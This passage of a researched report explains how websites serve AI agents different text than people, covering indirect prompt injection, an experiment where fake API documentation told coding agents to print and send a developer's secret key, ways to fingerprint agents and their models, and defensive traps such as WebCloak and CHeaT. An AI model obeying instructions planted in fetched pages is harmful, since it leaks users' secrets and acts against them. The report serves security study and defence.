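# Websites that show AI agents different text from what people see

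## What does it mean for a site to show AI agents different text?

A web server can send one text to a person and another to an AI agent that opens the same address. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out a task for someone, for example by fetching web pages or running commands. A coding agent is one that can read files and run commands on a programmer's machine or in a cloud workspace. Some site owners give agents a version without the menus and scripts that only people need. Others want to keep agents out, mislead them, or plant instructions in what they read.

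Suppose a developer needs the documentation for an API, the interface through which one program calls another. In a browser, the page shows ordinary reference material. When the developer gives a coding agent the same address and asks it to write code from the documentation, the agent receives a different page, which contains instructions to authenticate with a secret key first. The instructions include the name of the environment variable that holds the key (a setting stored on the developer's machine, where programmers often keep passwords and keys) and the command that prints it. If the agent complies, the key goes to whoever runs the site. The server then sends the real documentation, the agent finishes the job, and the developer gets working code with no sign that the key was taken. For *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built these two pages on an internal website at the software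 company JFrog to test coding agents.

### One address, many answers

The web's design does not tie an address to one fixed text. MDN's *Overview of HTTP*, a reference page for web developers, describes the exchange behind every page view. The visitor's software opens a connection to the server and sends a request containing a method (usually GET, for fetching something), the path of the page, and optional headers, which carry further information such as the visitor's preferred language. The server sends back a status code that reports success or failure, headers of its own, and the content, some or all of which it may generate on the spot. The requesting software is usually a browser, but it can be anything, and MDN gives the example of a robot that crawls the web to fill a search engine's index.

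The User-Agent request header contains the name the visiting software gives itself, and the sender can put anything there. It is normal for a website to choose which page to send based on such headers. O'Reilly's *Server-Driven Negotiation* lists two ways to do this. The server can match the visitor's Accept headers, which state preferences such as language, or it can vary its response by another header, such as User-Agent.

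HTTP, the protocol for these requests, is also stateless, which means the protocol itself doesn't link one request to the next. A person who opens an address to see what an agent read there sends a new request from different software and sees the server's response to that request rather than the agent's copy.

### How a page's text becomes an instruction

The human view is the text a person sees at an address, and the agent view is the text the model receives from the same address. The agent view enters the model's context, a running text that also holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool use. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that search the web and write reports with citations, calls this the widest trust boundary between the agent and the outside world. Any publisher can write a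 page, third parties decide how pages rank, and whatever the agent fetches "enters the model context directly".

An agent repeatedly reads information about its environment, reasons about what to do next, and acts. A sentence on a web page can therefore affect what the agent does next as well as what it reports. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material that an AI system will read, hoping the model will follow them against its user's wishes.

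*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that a stranger with no access to a conversation could carry out prompt injection by planting prompts in data the model was likely to retrieve. Until then, most people had thought of prompt injection as something a user did by typing hostile text into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues likened a model processing such data to a computer running arbitrary code. One of their early cases involved the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read and summarise the page a user had open. Instructions on that page steered the model even when they were invisible to the user.

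David C's December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, uses a comparison with SQL injection to explain why a model cannot simply treat a page as text to read and ignore any instructions in it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and badly written software runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command.

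A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the user's request and the fetched page. Developers can train a model to put its instructions above anything in the data that resembles an instruction, mark fetched text as data, and scan for injection attempts. These methods can make attacks less likely to succeed, but each adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers can fix SQL injection. The essay calls the result a "confused deputy", an older security term for a component with privileges that acts on behalf of someone without them. In the API documentation example, the site has no rights on the developer's machine, but the coding agent has many.

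### What counts and what does not

In this report, agent-conditional serving means sending an AI agent different content from what a human visitor gets at the same address, for whatever purpose. Cloaking is agent-conditional serving done to deceive, though the word is older and also covers deceiving search engines this way. Cloaking is a way of delivering text, while prompt injection is a kind of text, and each can occur without the other. For example, the Bing sidebar read an injection in a page that anyone could have downloaded. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), from the AI security company SPLX, describes a job candidate's cloaked page that contained no instructions but gave AI crawlers a CV with inflated titles and extra claims of leadership.

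Text hidden in a page that everyone receives falls outside the definition, although it may affect a model in the same way. An author can put a sentence in an HTML comment, colour it to match the background, or position it off the edge of the screen. People don't see the sentence, but their browsers still download it, so a scan of their copy can find it. If the site sends the hostile text only to agents, a scan of the human's copy can't find it. Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* makes the same distinction, noting that people will rarely spot an injection hidden in a shared page but security systems still can.

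A site can combine the two methods. In Zychlinski's account, the agent's version may look identical to the human one but contain hidden prompts, or it may be a different page altogether. Attacks that use scripts are harder to classify. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes pages where the hostile text is missing from the initial document and a script adds it during rendering, once the site has detected behaviour typical of agents. Everyone may receive this script. But if it requests the hostile text from the server only after detecting an agent, a scan of the human's copy would find some odd code and none of the text, so it seems right to count this as agent-conditional serving too.

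Ordinary personalisation also produces different pages at the same address. Cookies let a shop keep track of a basket, and a site can use a browser's language header to send a French reader a French page. These differences depend on who the person is or what they prefer, and another person with the same account and settings would see the same page. A person can't see the version meant for AI agents by changing their settings, and would have to pose as an agent to see it.

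TIME magazine's website serves AI agents very different text from what people see, though not to attack anyone. For *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) repeatedly requested one health article from the same machine, changing only the User-Agent header. When the header named Chrome or Safari, the server returned 303 KB of HTML, the full page with its design and scripts, but when it named ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, the server returned 13 KB of Markdown, a plain-text format that models can process easily. On some other pages, such as a list of the best inventions of 2025, the Markdown also contained sponsored questions and answers about Ally Bank that were missing from the human version. TIME does not deny this, and its chief operating officer explained the scheme to the trade press. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI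 agents*, each advertisement opens with a disclosure that names the client.

Whether this is cloaking depends on how much intent matters. *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* (Lane, 2026), which tested the site independently, calls it the textbook definition because the server sends materially different content depending on the visitor's user agent. Google's spam policy, written for search, is narrower and requires an intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users. A labelled advertisement doesn't fit that definition well, and Google's own search crawler gets the human page. But the label is in the agent's copy, so a person who reads an answer shaped by the advertisement may never learn that there was one. Search Engine Journal's *Why We Should Fear The Shadow Web We’re Building For AI* draws a more useful distinction between giving the same information in another format and giving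 different information to different audiences. By that distinction, the text of TIME's articles is only reformatted, but the bank's questions and answers are different information.

### The older kinds of cloaking

Deceptive sites were showing different pages to different visitors long before language models could browse the web. In search cloaking, the server checks the User-Agent header for the name of a search engine's crawler and sends the crawler a page built to rank well, while everyone else gets the standard page. The search results then send people to a page the search engine never evaluated. Google may rank such a site lower or remove it from its results.

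Phishing sites, which imitate a trusted login page to collect passwords, use the same trick against security scanners. In one common version that Zychlinski describes, the server checks the visitor's network address against a list of addresses that belong to security companies and data centres. It sends a harmless page to visitors on the list and the malicious page to visitors on home connections. The scanner finds nothing malicious, so the site stays online longer.

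In both of these practices, the person receives the page that will affect them. Someone who clicks on a search result can notice that it is not what they were looking for, and someone on a phishing page has the evidence on the screen, however well made the page is. Cloaking aimed at agents sends the hostile page to the agent and a harmless one to the person, who owns the key, gave the agent its task and could have stopped it. A careful user who opens the page to check is therefore falsely reassured. Luo and colleagues note that a reader who follows a citation in a research report finds a clean page, even if the agent read a poisoned one. If the citation will not open, the reader cannot tell whether the model made it up, the owner deleted the page, or the server had shown the agent something else.

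In Zychlinski's design, the server sends the harmless page to people, known security crawlers and any visitor it cannot classify. A phishing site that works from a list of scanners instead shows the malicious page to anyone it does not recognise. Mistakes are therefore much less damaging for the attacker who targets agents, who misses only one victim if the server takes an agent for a person. A phishing site may lose its whole operation if it takes a scanner for a person.

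Luo and colleagues coded 34 primary studies on the security of research agents and found that none specifically examined this reversal. Their table of attacks lists only one work for it, a 2011 paper on search engines. But their criteria exclude company blogs and studies that deal only with agents that operate websites, so the count understates what people have tried.

The practice has several names. Zychlinski wrote of a "parallel-poisoned web". SPLX called it "AI-targeted cloaking" or "agent-aware cloaking", and The Hacker News described AI-targeted cloaking as a variation of search engine cloaking. Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call it "dynamic cloaking" and cite Zychlinski's paper, so their account is not a separate discovery. These names refer to largely the same thing, and the versions described differ mainly in how much work the server does. Zychlinski's server checks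 many traits, including the visitor's network address and mouse movements, while SPLX used a single rule that sends a different page whenever the User-Agent header names ChatGPT or another AI service.

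## How can a web server tell that a visitor is an AI agent?

A User-Agent rule like SPLX's takes a line or two of server configuration, but it misses every agent that doesn't give its name. How hard those agents are to recognise depends mostly on how they read the web. Coding agents often use a command-line fetcher, which downloads a page with one request and without opening a browser. A cloud chatbot gets pages through its company's servers. A browsing agent clicks, scrolls and types in a real browser, either in the cloud or on the user's machine.

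### Names, addresses and headers

Many AI companies' crawlers and fetchers identify themselves in the User-Agent header, under names such as GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and ClaudeBot. Browsing agents tend to run on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and mostly send the same generic User-Agent as any other copy of it. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tools against nine websites, each with a different defence or combination of defences. The tools were three command-line scrapers, three programs for automating browsers, and six AI agents. All six agents got past the site that filtered by User-Agent. So did the command-line programs cURL and wget, even though they gave their real names, because the filter's list didn't include them.

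Names are also easy to fake, so some companies publish the network addresses their bots use. A site can then check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot comes from OpenAI. To catch cloud agents that give no name, a site can use a reputation service that labels data-centre addresses. But an agent on someone's laptop has that person's address, and some cloud agents use residential proxies, which route their traffic through home internet connections. In Fayolle and colleagues' data, the cloud agents Browser Use and Skyvern each arrived through more than 30 networks, and the reputation service labelled only 1 or 2% of their addresses as data centres, compared with 88% for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's cloud browsing agent.

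Commercial bot blocking can share these weaknesses. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browsing agents on a site protected by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of all websites. Both AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan were switched on, but six agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. The researchers think it recognised Manus by its declared identity, because Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, and the Claude and Perplexity agents on the test machines kept working.

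The Accept header is a newer signal. Cloudflare's *Introducing Markdown for Agents* (2026) describes a service that converts a page to Markdown when the visitor asks for it in this header. An ordinary browser doesn't ask for Markdown, so the request shows that the visitor is a program. Cloudflare noted in February 2026 that the coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode already made this request. The same month, the monitoring company Checkly tested seven agents for *The Current State of Content Negotiation for AI Agents (Feb 2026)*. Three of them, Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor, asked for Markdown by default, according to sysdesign-wiki, a reference site for software engineers. OpenAI's Codex did not, according to Plushcap's summary of the test.

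Checking this header misses most kinds of agent, but it does detect some coding agents, which may have access to a developer's keys. A site that relies on the header also has to handle caching correctly. SSW, a software consultancy, warns that unless the response includes the line "Vary: Accept", a cache can store the Markdown copy and give it to the next person who opens the page, which is a nuisance on an honest site. The same bug on a hostile site could show people the text meant for agents.

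### Scripts and traces of automation

A page can include a small script that reports back to the server when it runs. A command-line fetcher such as cURL downloads the script without running it, so the server receives a page request but no report. Many cloud chatbots look the same to the server. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of their test because these typically fetched pages much as cURL does, which made them trivial to detect. One of the nine defences, a free program called Anubis, makes the visitor's browser solve a small computation before the page loads. It stopped all three command-line scrapers but none of the six agents, because the agents run real browsers.

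The site owner can notice a missing report only after the server has sent the page. To choose the text beforehand, the owner can send a harmless page first, as a gate. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) suggests such a gate for protecting content from agents. The test also misclassifies people who have turned scripts off as fetchers.

If the script does run, it can look for signs that software is driving the browser. Browsers have a property for this, navigator.webdriver, which still exposes the standard automation programs Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer. Other signs are oddities of one company's setup. Fayolle et al. and Wang et al. both found that ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a 1280 by 960 pixel screen. Wang et al. also saw it paste text with Ctrl+V while reporting that it was on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

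A server can find some signs of an agent in the request headers, before any script runs. Kang and colleagues sent six agents through a set of test pages 30 times each, and four of them left out the header for the user's preferred language in nearly every request. Another agent, Browser Use, included it, but 89% of its requests contained combinations of headers that no real browser would send. For example, a real browser wouldn't label a request as being for an embedded image and also as not coming from any page.

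Attempts to hide these traces can create new ones. Crawl4AI, an open-source agent, has a stealth mode that reports an old browser version and gives a false address for the page it came from. With stealth mode on, it failed two checks that it otherwise passed, Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, but got past Cloudflare's bot-blocking settings, which had stopped the ordinary mode. Browser Use's stealth mode did worse than its ordinary cloud mode, apparently because it connected from data-centre addresses with a bad reputation instead of from home connections.

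Browser traits are less useful when several visitors share them. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 418 features derived from traits such as fonts, screen size and time zone, to sort visits into eight classes, one for each of seven agents and one for people. It reached an F1 score of 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how often a label is right with how many of the true cases the classifier finds. Most of the errors involved OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which had identical traits when they ran on the same Mac. No person shared a set of traits with an agent, but the volunteers used their own computers and the agents used the researchers'. An agent running in a volunteer's own browser might have been much harder to distinguish from the volunteer.

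### Network fingerprints

At the start of an encrypted connection, the visitor's software sends an unencrypted message called the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods the software supports. The contents and order of the list depend on the software, and a method called JA4 condenses them into a short code. The server can compute this code before it sends any of the page, and changing the User-Agent header doesn't alter it. A command-line fetcher that sends Chrome's User-Agent header will therefore usually have a code that doesn't match Chrome's.

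An agent that uses the owner's real copy of Chrome has the right one. Fayolle and colleagues found 21 different codes in their data, and the agents on local machines mostly shared theirs with human visitors. Cloud agents stood out more because each company runs many copies of the same setup, and the code alone was enough to identify every ChatGPT Agent visit. The researchers then trained classifiers to name the exact tool behind each visit, leaving out the command-line scrapers:

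| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encryption fingerprint (JA4) | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| Address and encryption fingerprint | 81% |
| Browser traits | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

A hostile site only needs to separate agents from people, which is easier than naming the exact tool. But the human visits came from the researchers on two Linux laptops, so the 99% figure may not hold for the variety of machines on the open web. A site can also recognise an agent without being able to stop it. The combined classifier almost perfectly identified both Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine, yet both got past all nine defences when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model.

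Kang and colleagues compared their six agents with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. Encryption and connection details gave an F1 of 0.74, and request headers gave 0.79. Both methods scored zero for Gemini because its requests looked almost the same as Claude's and ChatGPT's. The researchers suggest that the three may share infrastructure. The three models may also have been controlling the same kind of headless browser, which runs without a visible window. A site that sends every agent the same text would not need to tell the three apart. People were much easier to identify, with an F1 of 0.97 from connection details, although all the volunteers used one of the researchers' laptops. When the team removed features that could reveal the machine or network, the score for people fell to 0.84.

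Such scores usually come from whole sessions, but a site's operator may want to identify a visitor sooner. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' combined classifier had an F1 of just over 0.6 across all visitor types.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

A server can best recognise an agent that runs in an ordinary browser on its owner's machine by its behaviour. Wang and colleagues built a test website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. Seven agents each completed about 1,000 sessions, and 56 students did every task three times. A classifier using 50 measurements of typing, scrolling and mouse movement reached an F1 of 0.999, compared with 0.82 using browser traits.

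AI agents move the pointer, scroll and type differently from people. A person's pointer moves continuously across the page, while the tested agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Their scrolling jumped too. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Perplexity's Comet pasted text into forms, and Claude for Chrome normally filled a field without pressing any keys. When the researchers told it to type, its keystrokes came less than a millisecond apart. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed keys, with average gaps between 1 and 10 milliseconds. People typed far more slowly and much less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

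The near-perfect score depends on the classifier having been trained on the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised it above 0.93 again, so the traits are more useful than they look on their own. The combined classifier also needed about a minute of activity to perform at its best. None of the agents seemed to be trying to avoid detection. A developer could add mouse trails and uneven typing, which might work until detectors were trained to recognise the imitation.

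A bigger limitation for the attacks in this report is that many visits involve no behaviour to observe. A coding agent that fetches a page of documentation doesn't type, scroll or move a mouse. The server receives only one request, so detection has to rely on the name, address, headers and encryption fingerprint, which are often enough to identify command-line fetchers.

### Which model is visiting?

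A site that has detected an agent can also try to identify the model controlling it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and look for products on Amazon. All the models used the same harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. A script in the page recorded each action and its timing, and the researchers reduced every session to 41 measurements, such as the pause before the first action and how widely the clicks were spread.

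The average F1 was about 0.75, where guessing would give about 0.07. Some models were much easier to recognise. For example, the same type of classifier scored 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on one set of Wikipedia questions. Timing was the strongest clue. Adding random delays between actions made the original classifier less accurate, but when the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions, it did nearly as well as before.

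A site would need a lot of suitable data to do this. A classifier trained on one harness did no better than chance on another in most tests, though training on both brought the F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia also did badly on Amazon, and vice versa. The session has to be fairly long too, since the average F1 was only 0.27 after ten recorded events and reached 0.72 after about 100. The study also assumed that the site had already separated agents from people.

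Knowing which model an agent uses would help an attacker because models differ in which injected instructions they follow. An attacker who knows the model can choose an injection that has worked on it before and send everyone else a harmless page. Otherwise, the attacker has to use a generic injection, which may fail, or try many, which takes more effort and is easier to notice. A security auditor whose scanner uses a different model from the one targeted would find nothing wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues also describe pages that would make an expensive model reason at great length, with the user paying for it. They demonstrated the identification but did not build or test either kind of page.

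### Answers that come without a visit

All of these signals require the agent to visit the site, but a chatbot can answer a question about a page without visiting it. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced where chatbots get their text by building 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each page had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food, and the server filled them in differently for each combination of User-Agent and network operator. For example, if a chatbot gave Alice's home town as New York, and only Google's crawler had received that version of the page, the chatbot had probably got the text through Google.

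After two months, the researchers questioned 22 chatbots about the sites. They counted a match only if at least two details agreed, because the odds of two agreeing by coincidence were around one in a million. They could trace the sources of 18 chatbots, and ten of these returned text that the server had given to the search crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. For example, Claude's answers contained the text given to Brave's crawler, and Perplexity's contained text given to its own crawler and to Google's. The network addresses indicated that these were the real search crawlers and not scrapers using their names. Six chatbots returned text served to visitors with an ordinary browser's User-Agent, and Moonshot AI's Kimi used at least eight such browser names.

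The team then took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt file to the other ten to ask all crawlers not to visit them. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned text from both groups. They must have been using stored copies of the offline sites, either their own or a search engine's. Only Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chatbot, returned nothing from either group.

The text a site sends to a search crawler can therefore affect a chatbot's answers weeks later. For example, a chatbot that reads TIME through Google's index should get the human version of an article, without the advertisements for AI agents. An attacker who sends hostile text only to live agents will likewise miss chatbots that rely on an index. The attacker could reach those chatbots by sending the text to search crawlers too, but then the search engine could find it. A user can't easily tell from an answer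 whether the chatbot read the page live or through an index, or whether the server still sends that version.

Seiden and colleagues used 20 small sites and asked about people and companies by name, all from a single university network. A coding agent with an exact URL to read seems more likely to make a live request, and the server can then use any signals in that request to identify the agent.

| Signal | Agents it catches | Cost to the site |
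|---|---|---|
| User-Agent header | Crawlers, chatbot fetchers and command-line tools that give their real names | A line or two of configuration |
| Network address | Company crawlers, and cloud agents that don't use home connections | An up-to-date address list or a reputation service |
| Accept header that asks for Markdown | Some coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor | One rule and correct cache settings |
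| No sign that scripts ran | Command-line fetchers and many cloud chatbots | A small script, plus a gate page if the site wants to choose the text first |
| Traces of automation | Automated browsers, many cloud agents and some agents in stealth mode | Header checks, a fingerprinting script and regular updates |
| Encryption fingerprint | Command-line fetchers and most cloud agents | Access to connection data and a collection of known codes |
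| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | Browsing agents, including those on the user's own machine | A tracking script, sample sessions from each agent and about a minute of activity |
| Order and timing of actions | The particular model behind a browsing agent | Sample sessions for each model and harness, and around 100 recorded events |

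## When is a separate version for agents legitimate?

Many operators whose sites recognise AI agents don't intend to attack them. Some send the agent a smaller copy of the page, and others send nothing. A third group sends decoys or text designed to confuse the agent, which is harder to justify.

### The same page in another format

Web pages contain a lot of code that a model doesn't need. Cloudflare's post announcing its Markdown service is 16,180 tokens as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown. When an agent asks for Markdown in its Accept header (a form of content negotiation), Cloudflare fetches the HTML from the site's own server, converts it to Markdown and sends it to the agent.

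According to Cloudflare's documentation, *Markdown for Agents*, the agent's copy opens with the page's title, description and image address, if the page's code contains them. The main text follows, without the site's headers, footers, navigation, scripts or styling. Any structured data the page holds for search engines goes at the end.

Even a conversion done in good faith can change what a page means. Document360, which sells documentation software, warns in *How Cloudflare Serves Markdown to AI Agents Explained* (2026) that Cloudflare's conversion can lose heading levels and handle tabs and drop-down sections inconsistently. If a page has separate tabs for Windows and Linux, such a mistake could give the agent the wrong command.

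A site can also publish text for agents at a separate address. *The /llms.txt file, v2* (Howard, 2024) proposes a Markdown file called llms.txt, placed at the root of a site or in a folder such as /docs/. It contains the project's name, a short summary, any notes the reader needs, and lists of links with descriptions. The links should lead to Markdown copies of the site's pages, so an agent can read the short file first and fetch only what it needs. Coding agents looking for software documentation use these files most. Few people will open llms.txt, but anyone can do so in a browser and see the same text as an agent, so publishing one isn't agent-conditional serving.

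*The AI Crawler Block Index*, by the web-scraping company HasData, found llms.txt files on 7.4% of 10,894 popular sites and news sites in July 2026 and on 8.8% in September. Google tells site owners that its search engine doesn't use these files. But Lighthouse, the Google Chrome team's site-auditing tool, checks for the file and treats it as optional, according to Chrome for Developers' *llms.txt*.

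### Turning agents away

A site can use its robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay out, but crawlers don't have to comply. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers did so on the researchers' own websites. Most large AI companies respected the file, but ByteDance's crawler did not. The researchers also surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once they knew what it did, though most didn't trust AI companies to comply.

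Enforcement requires the server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, to refuse the request. HasData tested 2,096 sites by requesting each one twice from the same data-centre address, once as Chrome and once as GPTBot. In September 2026, news publishers returned a page for 83% of the Chrome requests and 47% of the GPTBot requests. Some of those refusals may have been aimed at impostors, because a site that checks network addresses could have noticed that the requests didn't come from the real GPTBot.

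A refused visitor may get status code 403 (forbidden) or 402 (payment required). Cloudflare uses 402 for crawlers that have no paid arrangement with the site. An agent that receives either code can tell its user that the page was unavailable. Other sites send a CAPTCHA or a script that the visitor's browser has to run. HasData notes that a simple fetcher can receive a success code along with a "please wait" page that never changes, and a model might mistake this page for the real content.

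Websites can refuse agents more clearly. For example, Cloudflare (2026) now offers a Markdown version of its own error pages to agents that request it. Each page explains what happened and what to do next, including whether to retry and how long to wait.

### Decoys, scrambled pages and traps

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a service that adds links, invisible to people, to the pages it gives suspected scrapers, but not to those it gives ordinary visitors or verified crawlers. The links lead to a network of pages that an AI model wrote in advance. These pages contain scientific facts that have nothing to do with the site. The facts are real because Cloudflare didn't want to spread misinformation. A scraper that follows the links wastes computing power. It also identifies itself as a bot, since no person would go four links deep, and Cloudflare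 uses the visit to improve its bot detection. Cloudflare prefers this to blocking because a block prompts the scraper's operator to try something else.

WebCloak changes the page itself. Li, Qiu and colleagues note in *WebCloak* that scraping agents rarely give a model the full HTML, which averaged 332,000 tokens on the pages they studied. Ordinary software first shortens the HTML, using standard tags to find the text and images. WebCloak replaces those tags with random names, and a script in the visitor's browser restores the images. In case an agent gets past this, the page also contains text hidden from people, which the researchers optimised to mislead the model, trigger its safety training or override its instructions.

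In tests on 237 saved pages from 50 popular websites, WebCloak reduced the share of images that leading scraping agents recovered from 88.7% to zero. More than 90% of the people in a user study noticed no harm to their browsing. The defence is meant for scrapers run by people with limited skill and money, so it may not stop someone willing to rebuild an agent to get around it. WebCloak sends everyone the same code, so it falls outside the strict definition of agent-conditional serving, but people and agents still see different content.

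Many agents compress a page into notes before using it. *Out of Sight* (2026) describes a newer defence that alters the page's text so that these notes lose information. In tests with two real agent tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, accuracy fell by 59.7%. A developer whose agent reads a protected page could therefore get a bad answer without knowing that the site had caused it.

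Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, built CHeaT to defend networks against AI agents that try to break in. It plants text in files and services that such an agent will read. Some of the text hides valuable systems behind misleading information, some is bait that exposes the intruder as an AI, and some sends the agent into loops. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the agent follows false leads, uses up its token budget and reports wrong findings to its operator.

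Ayzenshteyn and colleagues protected all 11 test machines, which were practice targets from hacking competitions. That result may not last. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist injected text and some attacking agents can recognise decoys and skip them. But most of CHeaT's 15 techniques don't depend on prompt injection.

### From Google's rule to a test

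Google's spam policy, the best-known rule about showing different pages to different visitors, defines cloaking by the intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. One of Google's examples is a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations and shows people a page about discount drugs. The other is a site that inserts text or keywords only when the visitor is a search engine. The policy makes an exception for paywalled articles, which a site may show to Google as long as Google sees what a person with access would see.

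In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies, including the one on cloaking, also cover AI answers in its search results, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reported. But the penalty is still a lower ranking or removal from Google's results. Someone who runs a site that sends hostile text only to coding agents may not care about ranking, and Google's crawler would never receive the text.

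Parts of the rule are still useful for judging what agents receive. Both examples are about what the page tells the visitor, rather than its layout or code. Under the paywall exception, the fair comparison is with what a person entitled to read the page would see. Intent is less useful because an outsider who compares the two texts can't see why the server sent them.

The rule also barely covers instructions, which matter much more for a visitor that can act on them. In Zychlinski's experiment, the fake documentation could have described the API perfectly and still been used to steal the developer's key. A test for agents therefore has to check whether a person who read the agent view would learn the same facts, and be asked for the same things, as someone entitled to read the human view.

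This same-substance test allows any change of format. A site that fails it isn't necessarily malicious, but the owner needs another justification for the difference.

### Applying the test

A Markdown version of a page that leaves out the adverts is normally legitimate. The adverts beside a news story aren't part of the story, and the publisher has chosen not to show them to agents. But a converter that strips headers and footers could also remove a notice that an article is sponsored, or a warning that documentation is out of date. The agent would then miss information that a person would see.

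A separate version that adds sales claims for agents is not legitimate, and it closely resembles Google's second example. TIME's questions and answers about Ally Bank are a case of this, even though they are labeled. TIME could fix the problem by also showing them on the page people see.

Setup steps written for agents are harder to judge, because the wording may differ for good reasons. The llms.txt file for FastHTML, a Python library, includes a warning that the library isn't compatible with the syntax of FastAPI, a similarly named one. That is acceptable if the ordinary documentation also explains this. An installation command is acceptable if people get the same command, and so is Cloudflare's advice on how long to wait after an error. A step that tells the agent to print an environment variable and send it to the site is not acceptable if the human page has no similar step. Cloudflare's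 documentation has a "View as Markdown" link on the human page, so developers can read a version meant for agents. This is good practice for honest sites, but a dishonest site could link to something other than what agents receive.

Decoys are designed not to help the agent that reads them, so they can be justified only by who receives them. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth is fairly mild, since its facts are true and it targets crawlers that Cloudflare suspects of ignoring a request to stay out. It mainly harms people whose agents are wrongly suspected. They pay for the agent to read irrelevant pages and don't find out why, whereas if the site had refused access, they would have known the agent was blocked. Cloudflare worries that blocking a bot would alert its operator, which makes sense for bulk scrapers but much less for an agent reading one page for one person.

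The hidden text in WebCloak is harder to defend, because it can mislead any model that reads the page, including one working for a paying customer. CHeaT is much easier to justify, since an intruder has no right to accurate information about the network. Its most aggressive technique gets the attacking agent to run untrusted code, which could give the defender access to the attacker's systems. *Say Shibboleth* classes similar techniques as hacking back and says they therefore aren't generally applicable. The attacking machine may also belong to another of the attacker's victims.

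The last case is an instruction to agents not to reuse the text. This is legitimate if the site's terms set the same rule for people. If only agents see the instruction, the site is asking something extra of them, but it is asking them to refrain from an action rather than take one, and they can report the request to the user. That seems acceptable when the instruction is stated plainly. It is less acceptable when the site designs the text to override the user's instructions, as Brach, Petrik and colleagues propose doing by combining scrambled content with defensive prompt injection.

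Sites would do better to keep such requests out of the page's text, where a model may confuse them with its user's instructions. They can use robots.txt or a "noai" tag in the page's code instead, although Liu and colleagues found that only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites used that tag in October 2024. Cloudflare's Markdown service uses a response header called Content-Signal. Unless the site has set its own value, this header permits agents to use the text for AI training, search and answering questions. Search Engine Journal advised publishers to check this before switching the service on, since they could otherwise grant permission unintentionally.

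### What publishers and users want

Publishers mainly complain that AI companies take their work and send few readers back. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloudflare's figure that in mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it referred. Publishers who depend on advertising or subscriptions earn almost nothing from this crawling, and automated traffic can also overload small sites.

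Bandara and colleagues nevertheless argue against blanket blocking. They think an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, and that sites should limit how fast agents make requests instead of shutting them out. The agent would have to identify itself, the person it represents and its purpose, though this requirement is itself disputed. It would also take on the person's obligations, so a reader who has to pay for an article would still have to pay when an agent reads it.

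Publishers and users often have different kinds of visit in mind. Liu and colleagues distinguish crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build search indexes, and fetchers that get a page because a user has just asked about it. Publishers have their strongest case against the training crawlers, because no reader is waiting for the page. Users can best defend the fetchers, whose visits are close to ordinary reading except that nobody sees the adverts.

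It seems reasonable to let publishers refuse any of these visits, provided they do so openly. After an open refusal, the agent's user can visit the page themselves or look elsewhere, which they would have no reason to do if the agent had received a false page.

### How honest versions give cover to hostile ones

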